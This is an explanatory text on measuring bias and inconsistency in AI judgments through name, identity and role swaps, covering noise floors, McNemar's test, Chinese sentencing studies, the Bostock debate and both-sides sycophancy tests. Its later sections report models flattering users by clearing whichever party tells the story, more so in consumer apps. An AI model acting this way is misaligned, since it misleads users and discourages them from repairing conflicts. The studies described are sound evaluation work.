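In the example, the floors are 50% and 48%, so $d = 49\% + 1\% = 50\%$. A ten-point difference in treatment adds only one point to the flip rate, even if the tester has measured both floors. Basu and Chakraborty found that name swaps flipped fewer than 5% of verdicts in every field they tested, and inferred that safeguards against demographic bias broadly work. They may be right, but a flip rate below the floor isn't enough to show that the safeguards work.

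### Counting flips by direction

The tester can recover the missing information by recording which way each verdict moved. In the example, Demir alone goes to prison in 30% of pairs and Hansen alone in 20%. The *net shift* is the share of pairs that flip in one direction minus the share that flip in the other. Here it is 10 percentage points, which equals $\delta$.

Now suppose that a tester runs 1,000 different case files, once under each name, and 80 of them flip. The noise floor is also about 8%. If the name makes no difference, each flip is as likely to go against Hansen as against Demir, so the 80 flips should behave like 80 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test checks this. With $b$ flips against Demir and $c$ against Hansen, the statistic is

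$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty.

| Flips against Demir | Flips against Hansen | Flip rate | Net shift | 95% interval for the net shift | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 8% | 4 points | 2.3 to 5.7 points | 20 |
| 41 | 39 | 8% | 0.2 points | −1.6 to 2.0 points | 0.05 |

A 60/20 split would arise by chance about once in 130,000 tests, so the system almost certainly leans against Demir. A 41/39 split is typical of coin tosses, but it would also fit a lean of one or two points, so it doesn't prove equal treatment. When only a few verdicts flip, the tester should use the exact version of the test, which computes the coin-toss probability directly.

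McNemar's test misses biases that cancel out. If the system is harsher on Demir in assault cases and harsher on Hansen in fraud cases, the flips may balance. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases in which the swap raised the probability of one outcome by ten points, and the test detected this 94.4% of the time. When the swap raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the rest, the test detected an effect only 5.2% of the time. A tester who suspects such a pattern can test assaults and frauds separately, or run both versions of each file many times and estimate $\delta$ for each case.

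### How many pairs and how many tests

Small tests miss even large biases. In the same simulation of a uniform ten-point shift, McNemar's test found it 0.4% of the time with 16 cases, 14.6% with 50 and 44.2% with 100. A standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift $\Delta$ when the flip rate is $D$ is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,D}{\Delta^2}.$$

At a flip rate of 8%, a tester needs about 390 pairs to detect a net shift of 4 points, 1,570 for 2 points and 6,280 for 1 point. A noisier system has a higher $D$ and needs more pairs. The pairs must come from different cases, because running one file ten times improves the estimate only for that file.

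A tester who runs many tests will also find some biases that don't exist. Basu and Chakraborty combined ten fields, three kinds of swap and eleven models into 330 tests. If no model had any bias, about 16 of these would still cross the usual 5% threshold. They therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the $K$ p-values (the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme) from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $i$ at which

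$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i}{K} \times 0.05.$$

The tester reports that result and all those ranked before it, and can expect at most about 5% of the reported findings to be false. With 330 tests, a single finding needs a p-value below 0.00015, while ten findings can all be reported if the tenth-smallest p-value is below 0.0015. A legal test that swaps dozens of attributes needs the same kind of correction.

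### Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of private quarrels

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured a noise floor alongside their flip rates. They had each of four models judge every original post three times, then counted the posts on which the three verdicts were not all the same. The posts were 2,939 Reddit dilemmas from January to March 2025, and the models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven edited versions of each post, which led to 129,156 judgments. Two people checked 100 of the edited posts and found that all preserved the core conflict.

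| Model | Flips after trivial edits | Flips after point-of-view edits | Three runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All models | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The researchers conclude that the 7.5% flip rate after trivial edits lies largely within the models' self-disagreement of 4% to 13%. But self-disagreement counts any disagreement among three runs, while a flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of the three original ones. If a model chooses one of two verdicts with probability 0.9, three runs fail to agree 27% of the time, but a new run contradicts the majority only 12% of the time. With two possible verdicts, random variation alone would produce flip rates between one third and two thirds of the figures in the last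 column, or roughly 3% to 5.5% for all models together. The trivial edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own, and for GPT-4.1 the flip rate exceeds even the uncorrected self-disagreement rate.

The point-of-view edits clearly had a larger effect. Retelling the post in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. Removing the references to Reddit but keeping the first person flipped 21.3%. Among the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, 1,852 went against the narrator and 1,254 in the narrator's favor. McNemar's statistic for that split is about 115. Up to eight judgments concern the same quarrel, so they aren't independent, but even a statistic one eighth as large would indicate a systematic lean against the narrator.

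The cause of these flips is less clear because the researchers changed the question along with the story. The prompt for the original posts named the Reddit forum and asked whether the poster was "the asshole", while the prompt for the edited versions used a different introduction and labels, such as "at fault". Some of the first-person edits changed little except the forum's slang, so the new labels may account for much of the 21.3%.

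Another of their experiments suggests that verdicts depend heavily on the form of the question. On a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, they compared three protocols: asking for the verdict before the explanation, asking for the explanation first, and putting the instructions in the system prompt, which is separate from the user's message. According to the paper's abstract, verdicts matched across the protocols only 67.6% of the time. An appendix gives somewhat higher averages, from 70.8% to 77.6% depending on the model. Extended thinking hardly improved Claude 3.7's consistency, as the model gave the same verdict under all three protocols for 69.2% of posts with it and 67.8% without it.

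When the models received the post without instructions, they blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when the prompt asked for a verdict first. They gave no verdict in 21.0% of their answers to unedited posts. A language model sorted these free-form answers into categories. It chose the same category as human raters only about half the time, but agreed with them much more often on whether the narrator was to blame.

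Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any edit to the story. But the comparison is biased toward this conclusion because the protocols were tested on a sample of 1,200 with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full set, 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other person, and these were the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped far more often (54.0% by one of the paper's figures, 30.2% by another) and made up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set.

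All four models were current in early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about today's systems. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five newer models kept 90% to 100% of their moral verdicts when the scenario was reworded, but it tested only ten pairs.

### Borderline cases and the choice of test cases

Flips cluster in ambiguous cases because a small push can change only a verdict that was already close. Huang models this with a logistic curve. Let $\theta$ be how strongly the model favors a verdict, $m$ the push from the wording, and $s$ how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. The probability of the verdict is

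$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}},$$

with a plus sign when the wording favors the verdict and a minus sign when it works against it. Take $m = s = 1$. If the model is torn ($\theta = 0$), the push changes the probability from 27% to 73%. If the model strongly favors the verdict ($\theta = 4$), the same push changes it from 95% to 99%.

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models were more likely to change their verdict after an edit on posts where their repeated verdicts varied more, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same pattern in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. They had the models judge 240 short moral stories, replied with an opposing opinion and asked again. As a control, they repeated each exchange without the opinion. The opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on stories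 where the model's earlier verdicts were divided than on those where all 21 earlier runs agreed. But so many stories had unanimous verdicts that these stories still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most.

The overall flip rate depends heavily on which cases the tester picks. Almost any system will look consistent on clear cases, such as a burglar caught on camera with the jewelry, and erratic on appeals that split the judges. Testers should include both kinds and report their flip rates separately. If they also want a single figure, they should weight the two rates by how often each kind of case comes up in actual use.

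Testers should use different runs to identify borderline cases and to count flips. Suppose a model convicts in nineteen runs out of twenty, and the tester happens to compare its one acquittal with the verdict on the swapped version. That acquittal would mark the case as borderline and probably also produce a flip, so borderline cases would seem more likely to flip even if the swap had no effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided this by measuring the spread of verdicts on fourteen runs and counting flips against a fifteenth.

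## Swapping the identity of the parties in legal cases

A case file can reveal a party's identity in many places, and an identity swap has to change all of them. Suppose a tester wants to know whether Peter Hansen would get a different sentence as a woman. Renaming him Petra isn't enough if a witness saw "a bearded man" and the file mentions a wife and a stay in a men's prison. If the tester overlooks the beard, the file will contradict itself, and the model may change the sentence because of the contradiction.

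### Building the swapped files

The tester finds every sentence that reveals a party's attribute, changes them all, and leaves the rest alone. For the Chinese judgments in *LLMs on Trial*, Hu and colleagues started from sentences that legal experts had marked as revealing, for example, the defendant's education. They searched each file for the marked wording. Where they found no match, they used a language model to look for passages with the same meaning, and experts reviewed its choices. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) applies the method to private quarrels. In one, a man complains that his boyfriend drops dried-up contact lenses all over their home. The researchers wrote four versions, one for each combination of the partners' sexes, and changed only the words that mark gender.

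Chinese judgments don't record some attributes, such as the judge's savings or sexual orientation, so Hu and colleagues added a sentence stating them. When an added sentence might contradict the rest of the file, they told the model which to believe. For example, they told it that the crime occurred in a rural area and that this statement prevailed over any conflicting description further down. This saves the tester from rewriting the whole file, but it also draws attention to the attribute. A model may react more strongly to it than to the same fact mentioned in passing in a witness statement.

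A first name usually signals both sex and ethnicity, and it may have an effect of its own. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI triage in emergency departments, separates these effects by testing several versions of each case. The main version changes both the patient's sex and name. Another changes only the sex, so a 59-year-old woman called Keisha becomes a man called Keisha. A third replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name, and a fourth removes both name and sex. Replacing Keisha with Aaliyah changes neither sex nor race, so any changes in the triage decision must come from the name itself or from random variation.

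The tester also has to drop cases where the law makes the swapped attribute relevant. When Hu and colleagues varied the defendant's occupation or education, they left out bribery, embezzlement and other crimes that officials commit in office. When they varied age, they left out defendants under 18 or over 75, whom Chinese law treats differently. *EQUITRIAGE* similarly excludes pregnancy and prostate complaints from its sex swaps.

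Finally, the model has to judge each version in a separate conversation. If it received Hansen's and Demir's files together, it could detect that only the name differs and give both men the same sentence, even though it might sentence them differently in actual use, where it would receive only one of the files.

The same procedure works for tasks that don't require a verdict. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test set of Korean judicial tasks, tests whether a model can tell if a statement about a decision, such as a summary, is true. It records a bias when changing a party's gender, nationality, region of origin or social class changes the model's answer.

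### Sixty-five attributes in Chinese judgments

Hu and colleagues combined each of 1,100 judgments with each of the 161 possible values of 65 attributes, producing 177,100 versions. Twenty-five attributes concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's sex, the victim's religion or the season. The other 40 concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers prompted the models to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to return a sentence in months without explanation.

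To measure bias, the researchers ran a regression for each attribute and model. Let $i$ be the case and $v$ the version:

$$\ln(\text{months}_{iv} + 1) = \gamma + \sum_j \alpha_j T_{jv} + \beta_i + \varepsilon_{iv}.$$

Here $T_{jv}$ is 1 if the version has a particular value of the attribute, such as "female", and 0 otherwise. The term $\beta_i$ is a *fixed effect*, a separate constant for each case that accounts for everything its versions share, such as the victim's injuries. As a result, $\alpha_j$ depends only on differences between versions of the same case, and isn't affected by murders carrying longer sentences than thefts. With two versions per case, $\alpha_j$ is the average difference between their log sentences. Small differences in logs are approximately percentage differences, so the coefficient of −0.028 for female defendants in the Chinese model GLM 4 means about 3% less prison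 time, which would take 1.7 months off a five-year sentence.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in $\alpha_j$, but they all count toward the flip rate, which Hu and colleagues call inconsistency. A model can be low on one measure and high on the other. GLM 4 Flash changed its output in only 7.5% of comparisons but had a statistically significant lean on 26 attributes, while LFM 40B changed its output in 58.8% of comparisons but had a significant lean on only 12.

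Some of those leans would appear by chance. Each attribute needs one value as a reference, which leaves 161 − 65 = 96 comparisons per model. Hu and colleagues count a comparison as significant at $p \leq 0.1$, so an unbiased model would still produce about ten significant results. The probability that it produces at least $k$ is

$$\Pr(K \geq k) = \sum_{l=k}^{96} \binom{96}{l}\, 0.1^{\,l}\, 0.9^{\,96-l}.$$

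At temperature zero, the counts of significant attributes for 15 models ranged from 12 to 39. LFM 40B had the lowest count, and chance alone would produce 12 or more about a quarter of the time. The next lowest count was 19, and chance would produce 19 or more about three times in a thousand. The published counts include each attribute only once, even if several of its values are significant, so this comparison, if anything, understates the evidence of bias. Hu and colleagues conclude that 14 of the 15 models are systematically biased.

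These leans may not all be prejudices. A significant coefficient shows that the new words affected the sentence the model gave, but even harmless words can do that. At least three models gave sentences 1.5% to 2.7% shorter when the crime happened at 3 p.m. rather than 9 a.m., which is probably not a sign of prejudice. Without control edits to show how large such effects usually are, GLM 4's 3% effect for women is hard to interpret. LFM 7B gave sentences 40% shorter when the judge had no savings. That effect is much too large to dismiss in this way, though it doesn't match a familiar prejudice.

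Hu and colleagues also write that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human courts, for example in more lenient treatment of women. The significant effects listed in their appendix for most of the models don't support this claim.

| Version, compared with the reference | Models with longer sentences | Models with shorter sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Female defendant (male) | 6, by 4–11% | 3, by 3–4% |
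| Ethnic-minority defendant (Han Chinese) | 2, by 2–4% | 6, by 6–13% |
| Defendant registered in another province (local) | 2, by 1% | 2, by 2% |
| Defendant without savings (a million yuan) | 1, by 8% | 8, by 2–12% |
| Case before a high court (primary court) | 11, by 2–10% | none |

The models disagreed about women, though most of those affected by the defendant's sex were harsher on women. They agreed much more about poor defendants, whom they mostly favored. All agreed about the high court, but higher courts tend to hear more serious cases, so a model may treat the court as evidence of the crime's seriousness.

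The paper's text gives the average inconsistency at temperature zero as both "over 15%" and around 18%, but the 15 values in its table average 20.6%. Two very noisy models, LFM 40B and DeepSeek R1-32B, raise that average. The median is 17.3%, and the mean without those two models is 15.0%. None of these figures measures how often the attribute caused the change, because the main experiment didn't measure a noise floor. At temperature 1, the average over 13 models was 67%. The attributes were the same, so most of the increase must be random variation.

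Random variation also hides bias. Of the twelve models run at both temperatures, eleven had fewer attributes with a significant lean at the higher temperature. For Microsoft's Phi 4, the number fell from 39 to 12 while inconsistency rose from 17% to 77%. The most likely reason is that a lean is harder to detect when sentences vary more. A vendor could therefore make a system look fairer in such a test by making it less consistent.

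Hu and colleagues found the same pattern between models. Noisier models had fewer detectable biases, and models that came closer to the real sentences had more. Both correlations depend heavily on LFM 40B, which was the noisiest and least accurate of the 15 models and had the fewest detectable biases. In the published table, the number of detectable biases has a correlation of −0.62 with inconsistency and −0.70 with average error. Without LFM 40B, the correlations weaken to −0.34 and −0.42, and neither is statistically significant. The comparison between temperatures is better evidence that noise hides bias, and there is little evidence that accuracy leads to bias.

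None of the models was accurate. Their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, usually because they were too long. Nearly all the effects in the table are small compared with these errors, which every defendant would face. The models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most are small and don't reason before answering. Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were less biased, but their sample includes no model comparable to a current leading system.

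### A flip rate close to the noise floor

Basu and Chakraborty tested newer models in February 2026 with ICE-GUARD, a set of 3,000 short cases from ten fields, including criminal justice, hiring and finance. A demographic swap changes details such as a person's name, from James Smith to Jamal Washington. An authority swap changes the prestige of a source, for example by attributing a stock tip to a retail investor's blog instead of a top analyst at JP Morgan. A framing swap restates the same fact, such as 95% of patients surviving, in different terms, such as 5% dying. Across 11 models, demographic swaps changed the decision in an average of 2.2% of cases, authority swaps in 5.8% and framing swaps in 5.0%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that models are now more susceptible to prestige and framing than to demographics.

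The flip rate for authority is less than one percentage point above the study's noise floor of about 5%, and the samples are too small to distinguish that difference from noise. Each model judged only about 300 of the 3,000 cases in the main test, or about 100 for each kind of swap. Across all the models, the 95% interval for the authority rate is roughly 4.5% to 7.5%. The floor comes from 300 pairs, so its interval is wider, roughly 3% to 8%. The average for authority is therefore compatible with no effect. Altogether, the models flipped on 140 of 3,257 pairs, or 4.3%, which is below the floor.

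Basu and Chakraborty checked whether these 140 flips were noise by comparing the model's reasons for its two decisions. They called a flip spurious if the two sets of reasons implied each other, and reasoned if they didn't. By this measure, 80% were reasoned. But a model that changes its decision at random will usually give different reasons too, so this check can't rule out noise.

Flip rates also varied widely between fields. In finance, authority swaps flipped 22.6% of decisions and framing swaps flipped 20.4%. In hiring, authority swaps flipped 10.9%. The lower ends of these three intervals (15.7%, 13.9% and 6.4%) are all above the floor. Without finance, the averages would fall to 3.9% for authority and 3.3% for framing. The study gives good evidence that prestige and framing influence investment advice, although an analyst's employer may be some evidence about the stock.

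Basu and Chakraborty's study provides very little evidence for or against bias in legal verdicts. In criminal justice, demographic swaps flipped 3.7% of about 110 pairs, or four decisions. In the "legal" category, where the models assess the merits of a case, they flipped one. Basu and Chakraborty don't report which way the verdicts moved, so nobody can check for a net shift. The cases may also have been too easy for a moderate prejudice to change the verdict. In one, the model chooses between a diversion program, probation and prison for a first-time offender with a steady job who was arrested with two grams of marijuana.

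A smaller experiment with more realistic cases suggests the opposite. Basu and Chakraborty built 300 cases from the charges, ages and earlier offenses in ProPublica's COMPAS records and gave them to GPT-5.2. Changing the defendant's name or race flipped 7.5% of 200 verdicts. Changing the source of the risk assessment flipped 14% of 50, and presenting the case in terms of rehabilitation instead of reoffending flipped 16% of 50. The intervals for source and framing lie above 5%, but the interval for name and race starts at 4.6%. Real records may also produce more random flips than invented ones, and the researchers didn't separately measure the rate of random flips for these cases.

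### Victims, companies and expert witnesses

A test can change a party's status while keeping their name, sex and ethnicity the same. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether models rate people's character more highly when they have suffered a wrong. In the story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia acts the same way in both, so her rating should stay the same. On a nine-point scale, five models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher when the classmate broke the iPad, compared with about 0.5 points for people in an earlier experiment.

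Liu also reports that the models, unlike people, didn't judge a victim of sexual assault less favorably if she had first consented to intimacy and then wanted to stop. This finding has almost no support, because only the two ChatGPT models rated both the victim who had consented at first and the one who never had, and they gave each the maximum of nine points. Ratings at the top of the scale can't show whether a model would have favored either woman.

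The remaining swaps changed the prestige of the expert witness or the defendant. When an expert witness came from Ohio State instead of Yale, the rated likelihood of a death sentence rose by 0.1 to 0.6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 in research on human jurors. But individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9, and each average comes from about ten runs, so differences this small could easily be random. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who embezzled about a year more than a receptionist who did the same. In three other models, the gap was about three months at most, and the doctor did not always get the longer sentence.

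The clearest effect was on damages for employment discrimination. All five models awarded more against a prestigious company than against an ordinary one, with ratios from 1.6 to 3.1, compared with about 3 for human juries. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest ratio, and its awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. If its average against the prestigious company comes from ten runs, leaving out the single $325 million award lowers the ratio from 3.1 to 1.9. Liu used one story for each comparison, so even a reliable difference might not hold in another lawsuit.

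### What to hold fixed

Even careful editing can't change only the defendant's sex in the Petra Hansen case, because the defendant has a wife. If the tester keeps the wife, the swap also changes the defendant's sexual orientation. If the tester replaces her with a husband, the orientation stays the same, but two people have changed sex.

U.S. Supreme Court justices divided over the same choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Gerald Bostock lost his county job after joining a gay softball league, and the Court decided his case together with those of another gay man and a transgender woman. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. Six justices held that firing someone for being gay or transgender violates this rule, and three dissented, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

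Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, asked whether the outcome would differ if only the employee's sex changed. He imagined two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are alike in every other respect that matters to the employer. If the employer fires only the man, he loses his job for something the employer tolerates in a woman, so his sex is a cause of the firing.

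According to OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County*, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the employees being compared differ in sexual orientation as well as in sex. To isolate sex, he argued, one would have to compare a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to women, and an employer who fires both treats the sexes alike. He added that an employer could refuse all gay applicants without ever learning their sex. The majority answered that applicants can't say whether they are gay without taking their own sex into account. In a separate dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that, in ordinary language, Bostock lost his job for being gay, not for being a man.

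For a tester, the two comparisons can give opposite results on the same system. Suppose it adds four months to the sentence of anyone with a spouse of the same sex:

| Defendant | Spouse | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Wife | 14 months |
| Man | Husband | 18 months |
| Woman | Husband | 14 months |
| Woman | Wife | 18 months |

The man who has a husband is sentenced to 18 months. If the tester changes only the defendant's sex, as Gorsuch did, the sentence falls to 14 months and the system fails the test. If the tester also changes the spouse's sex, as Alito would, the sentence stays at 18 months and the system passes. A tester who runs all four versions but averages over the spouses gets 16 months for both men and women, and finds no effect of sex.

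The four versions of the quarrel about contact lenses allow both comparisons if the tester reports each combination separately. In the original, both partners are men, so changing only the narrator's sex turns a gay couple into a straight one. Which comparison counts as a test for sex bias depends on the law or moral principle behind the test, and *Bostock* settled this only for one employment statute. The tester can often avoid the dispute by listing sexual orientation as a separate excluded attribute. The system in the table then fails under either comparison.

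### Whether anyone can switch race

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, argues that race can't be switched in the way such tests assume. Her article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) takes its title from a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white makeup to learn how white people treat one another. The sketch treats race as a surface feature that can change while the rest of the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann thinks much research on discrimination makes the same assumption.

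Kohler-Hausmann sees race as a social category. In her view, being Black in the United States partly means occupying a certain position in a society that has long sorted people by race in housing, schooling and policing. A researcher who compares a Black and a white defendant with the same neighborhood, schooling and criminal record may therefore have held fixed part of what race is, not just separate variables that accompany it. She also argues that "discrimination" is a moral term, so applying it to a difference in treatment requires an account of what the category is and why acting on it is unfair, which an experiment can't provide.

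Kohler-Hausmann's objection matters for the assault pair, in which Hansen and Demir each have one earlier conviction. Suppose the police in their city stop young men with Turkish names far more often than others. Demir's conviction is then weaker evidence of frequent offending than Hansen's, because the police would have caught Hansen less often for the same conduct. A system that gives both men 14 months passes the swap test, but someone who shares her view could still say it treats Demir unfairly, because it treats the two records as equivalent.

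Defenders of such experiments reply that the experiments don't need to change anyone's race. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying the effect of the race that a decision-maker perceives, which an experimenter can change without changing the person's own race. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2022) develops this reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. When researchers send employers the same résumé under different names, they change a signal of race, and they can study the effect of that signal like any other cause, whether or not race itself is socially constructed.

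The reply works especially well for AI systems. A model receives only the file, so a tester who replaces "Hansen" with "Demir" knows exactly which words changed and doesn't have to imagine Hansen with a different childhood. If the model's sentencing decisions then differ by more than random variation and trivial edits would explain, the name caused the difference. Kohler-Hausmann's objection still limits what the tester can infer, because the result concerns only one signal. A system that ignores the name may still react to Demir's neighborhood, his mosque or the broken grammar in his police statement.

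In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a composite of many elements, including skin color, dialect, religion, neighborhood and social status, some of which a researcher can vary one at a time. A tester can likewise swap the name in one version of a case, the neighborhood in another and the dialect in a third, and report the effect of each. Some of these elements may also matter to the case for reasons other than race. For example, the neighborhood may affect whether a witness could have seen the assault. The tester should therefore list each element separately among the relevant differences.

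*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) instead swaps the defendant's whole background. It uses 500 invented American criminal cases, each with two possible defendants. One has a background that fits a common stereotype and should appeal to either liberals or conservatives. The other has a background that contradicts the stereotype, such as a wealthy and successful member of a disadvantaged minority. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, played twelve jurors with different political views. Nearly all the models were more lenient toward the stereotypical defendant when the juror's politics matched the background, and harsher when they clashed. Because these effects are opposite, averaging over all the jurors could hide them.

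Because the prompt assigned the jurors their politics, the study mainly shows how models portray biased people. A model without such instructions might treat both defendants alike. The two defendants' backgrounds can also differ in wealth, occupation and family at once, so the results can't show which difference the simulated jurors reacted to. To find out, a tester would have to swap each one separately, and would still have to decide which ones count as part of the defendant's race.

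## Reversing the roles in a moral conflict

Suppose that Ann read Ben's messages because she suspected him of hiding a debt. She asks a chatbot whether she did wrong, and the next day Ben asks the same chatbot about the same quarrel. If both report the same facts, it must blame the same person both times. The tester records whether the system blames or clears the teller each time, which gives four possible outcomes:

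| When Ann tells it | When Ben tells it | Outcome | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the teller | Clears the teller | Ann at fault both times | A stable verdict, right or wrong |
| Clears the teller | Blames the teller | Ben at fault both times | A stable verdict, right or wrong |
| Clears the teller | Clears the teller | Teller cleared both times | The system sides with whoever asks, or finds nobody at fault |
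| Blames the teller | Blames the teller | Teller blamed both times | The system is hard on whoever asks, or finds both at fault |

The first two outcomes pass the test, but a system that always blames the woman would pass too, by blaming Ann both times. To catch it, the tester also has to swap who did what, so that Ben reads Ann's messages. The last two outcomes are flips only if exactly one person is at fault. A tester can settle this by allowing "both" and "neither" as answers. Answering "neither" on both days is then consistent, while answering "the other person" on both days is a contradiction.

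Over many quarrels, let $c$ be the share in which the system clears the teller both times and $d$ the share in which it blames the teller both times. The flip rate is $c + d$, and the net shift toward the teller is $c - d$. If the system clears a share $a$ of the tellers on one side and a share $b$ of those on the other, then

$$a + b = 2c + (1 - c - d), \quad\text{so}\quad c - d = a + b - 1.$$

A system that decides each teller's verdict by coin toss clears both sides in $c = 25\%$ of quarrels and blames both in $d = 25\%$, so it has no lean ($c - d = 0$). A system that clears 70% of tellers at random has $c = 49\%$ and $d = 9\%$, a lean of 40 points. The share of quarrels in which a system clears both sides is therefore hard to interpret without the share in which it blames both.

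### Clearing both sides

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, ran a both-sides test on quarrels from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. They started with 2,000 posts whose teller the forum had cleared. GPT-4o selected those in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrote them from that person's side, which left 1,591 pairs. Eleven models then judged both versions, with "at fault" and "not at fault" (in the forum's cruder terms) as the only permitted answers. If $p_i$ is an original post, $p_i'$ its rewritten version and $m$ the model's answer, the score is

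$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{m(p_i) = \text{not at fault}\}\;\mathbb{1}\{m(p_i') = \text{not at fault}\},$$

which is $c$ in the notation above. Cheng and colleagues call this *moral sycophancy*, one of several ways in which a model can protect a user's self-image when criticism would be in order.

On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of the pairs. The four commercial models averaged 23%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 15% each, GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. The seven open-weight models averaged 62% and ranged from 49% to 68%.

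Testing both sides of a conflict helps show whether a model favors the user or applies an unusual moral standard. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, models cleared the teller in 51% of posts where a Reddit forum had blamed the teller. The models may have been flattering the user, or they may just have been more forgiving than the forum. In Buchan (2026), *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, a small, older model had a stable preference for books over movies. It agreed 90% of the time with a user who preferred books, which could have passed for flattery if tested alone, and disagreed about as often with a user who preferred movies. On cats against dogs and tea against coffee, it agreed with users on both sides.

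A chatbot that agrees with both sides of a quarrel can do harm. In another part of the 2025 study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. If Ann and Ben both consult a sycophantic chatbot, each may wait for the other to apologize.

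Cheng and colleagues' 2026 test still has a weakness, because they report how often the models cleared both sides but not how often they blamed both. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would clear both sides in 25% of pairs. Three of the commercial models scored below that, so their scores alone don't show a lean toward the teller. The highest scores do, because a model that clears both sides in 68% of pairs can blame both in at most 32%, which is a lean of at least 36 points. Each model also judged each version only once, so the study doesn't measure how often a verdict would change by chance.

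The researchers also collected free-form replies and had GPT-4o score them. The replies validated both parties' feelings in 60% of the pairs and accepted both parties' framing in 76%. These figures are weaker evidence of inconsistency, since a good mediator might sympathize with both Ann and Ben. *FIGS* (2026) similarly objects that ELEPHANT's scorers for single replies count warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed all three scorers, although most failed *FIGS*'s own measure of appropriate validation.

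Flattery of the user may not be the main reason why models clear both sides, since a story told from one person's side tends to favor that person, whoever submits it. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, down from 40%, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 68%, up from 67%.

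### Newer models and consumer apps

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on four newer models with 1,000 of the same pairs. They tested each model both through its API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use, and through the app or website that the public uses.

| Model | API, default settings | API, temperature zero | Consumer app |
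|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 10.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 22.0% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | not available | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 88.9% | 43.0% |

The figures are the shares of pairs in which the model cleared both sides. Through the API, the three American models scored about as well as their makers' models in the earlier study, and DeepSeek scored worse than its predecessor (65%). In the apps, the three American models cleared both sides much more often, so testing only through the API would have understated the problem for ordinary users. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, but they can't identify the cause from this study. They suggest that DeepSeek's opposite result may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That seems unlikely, since DeepSeek had by far the highest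 rate through the API.

This study measured random variation, at least in the apps, where the researchers submitted every prompt three times. For 91.4% of the pairs, all three runs agreed on whether the model cleared both sides. Any two runs therefore differed on about 5.7% of pairs on average, because when three yes-or-no results aren't unanimous, two of the three comparisons disagree. Coin tosses would have produced unanimous results for only 44% of the pairs, so random answers can't explain why the models cleared both sides in much the same quarrels each time.

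The researchers turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, and reasoning may help. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3, though both are older models.

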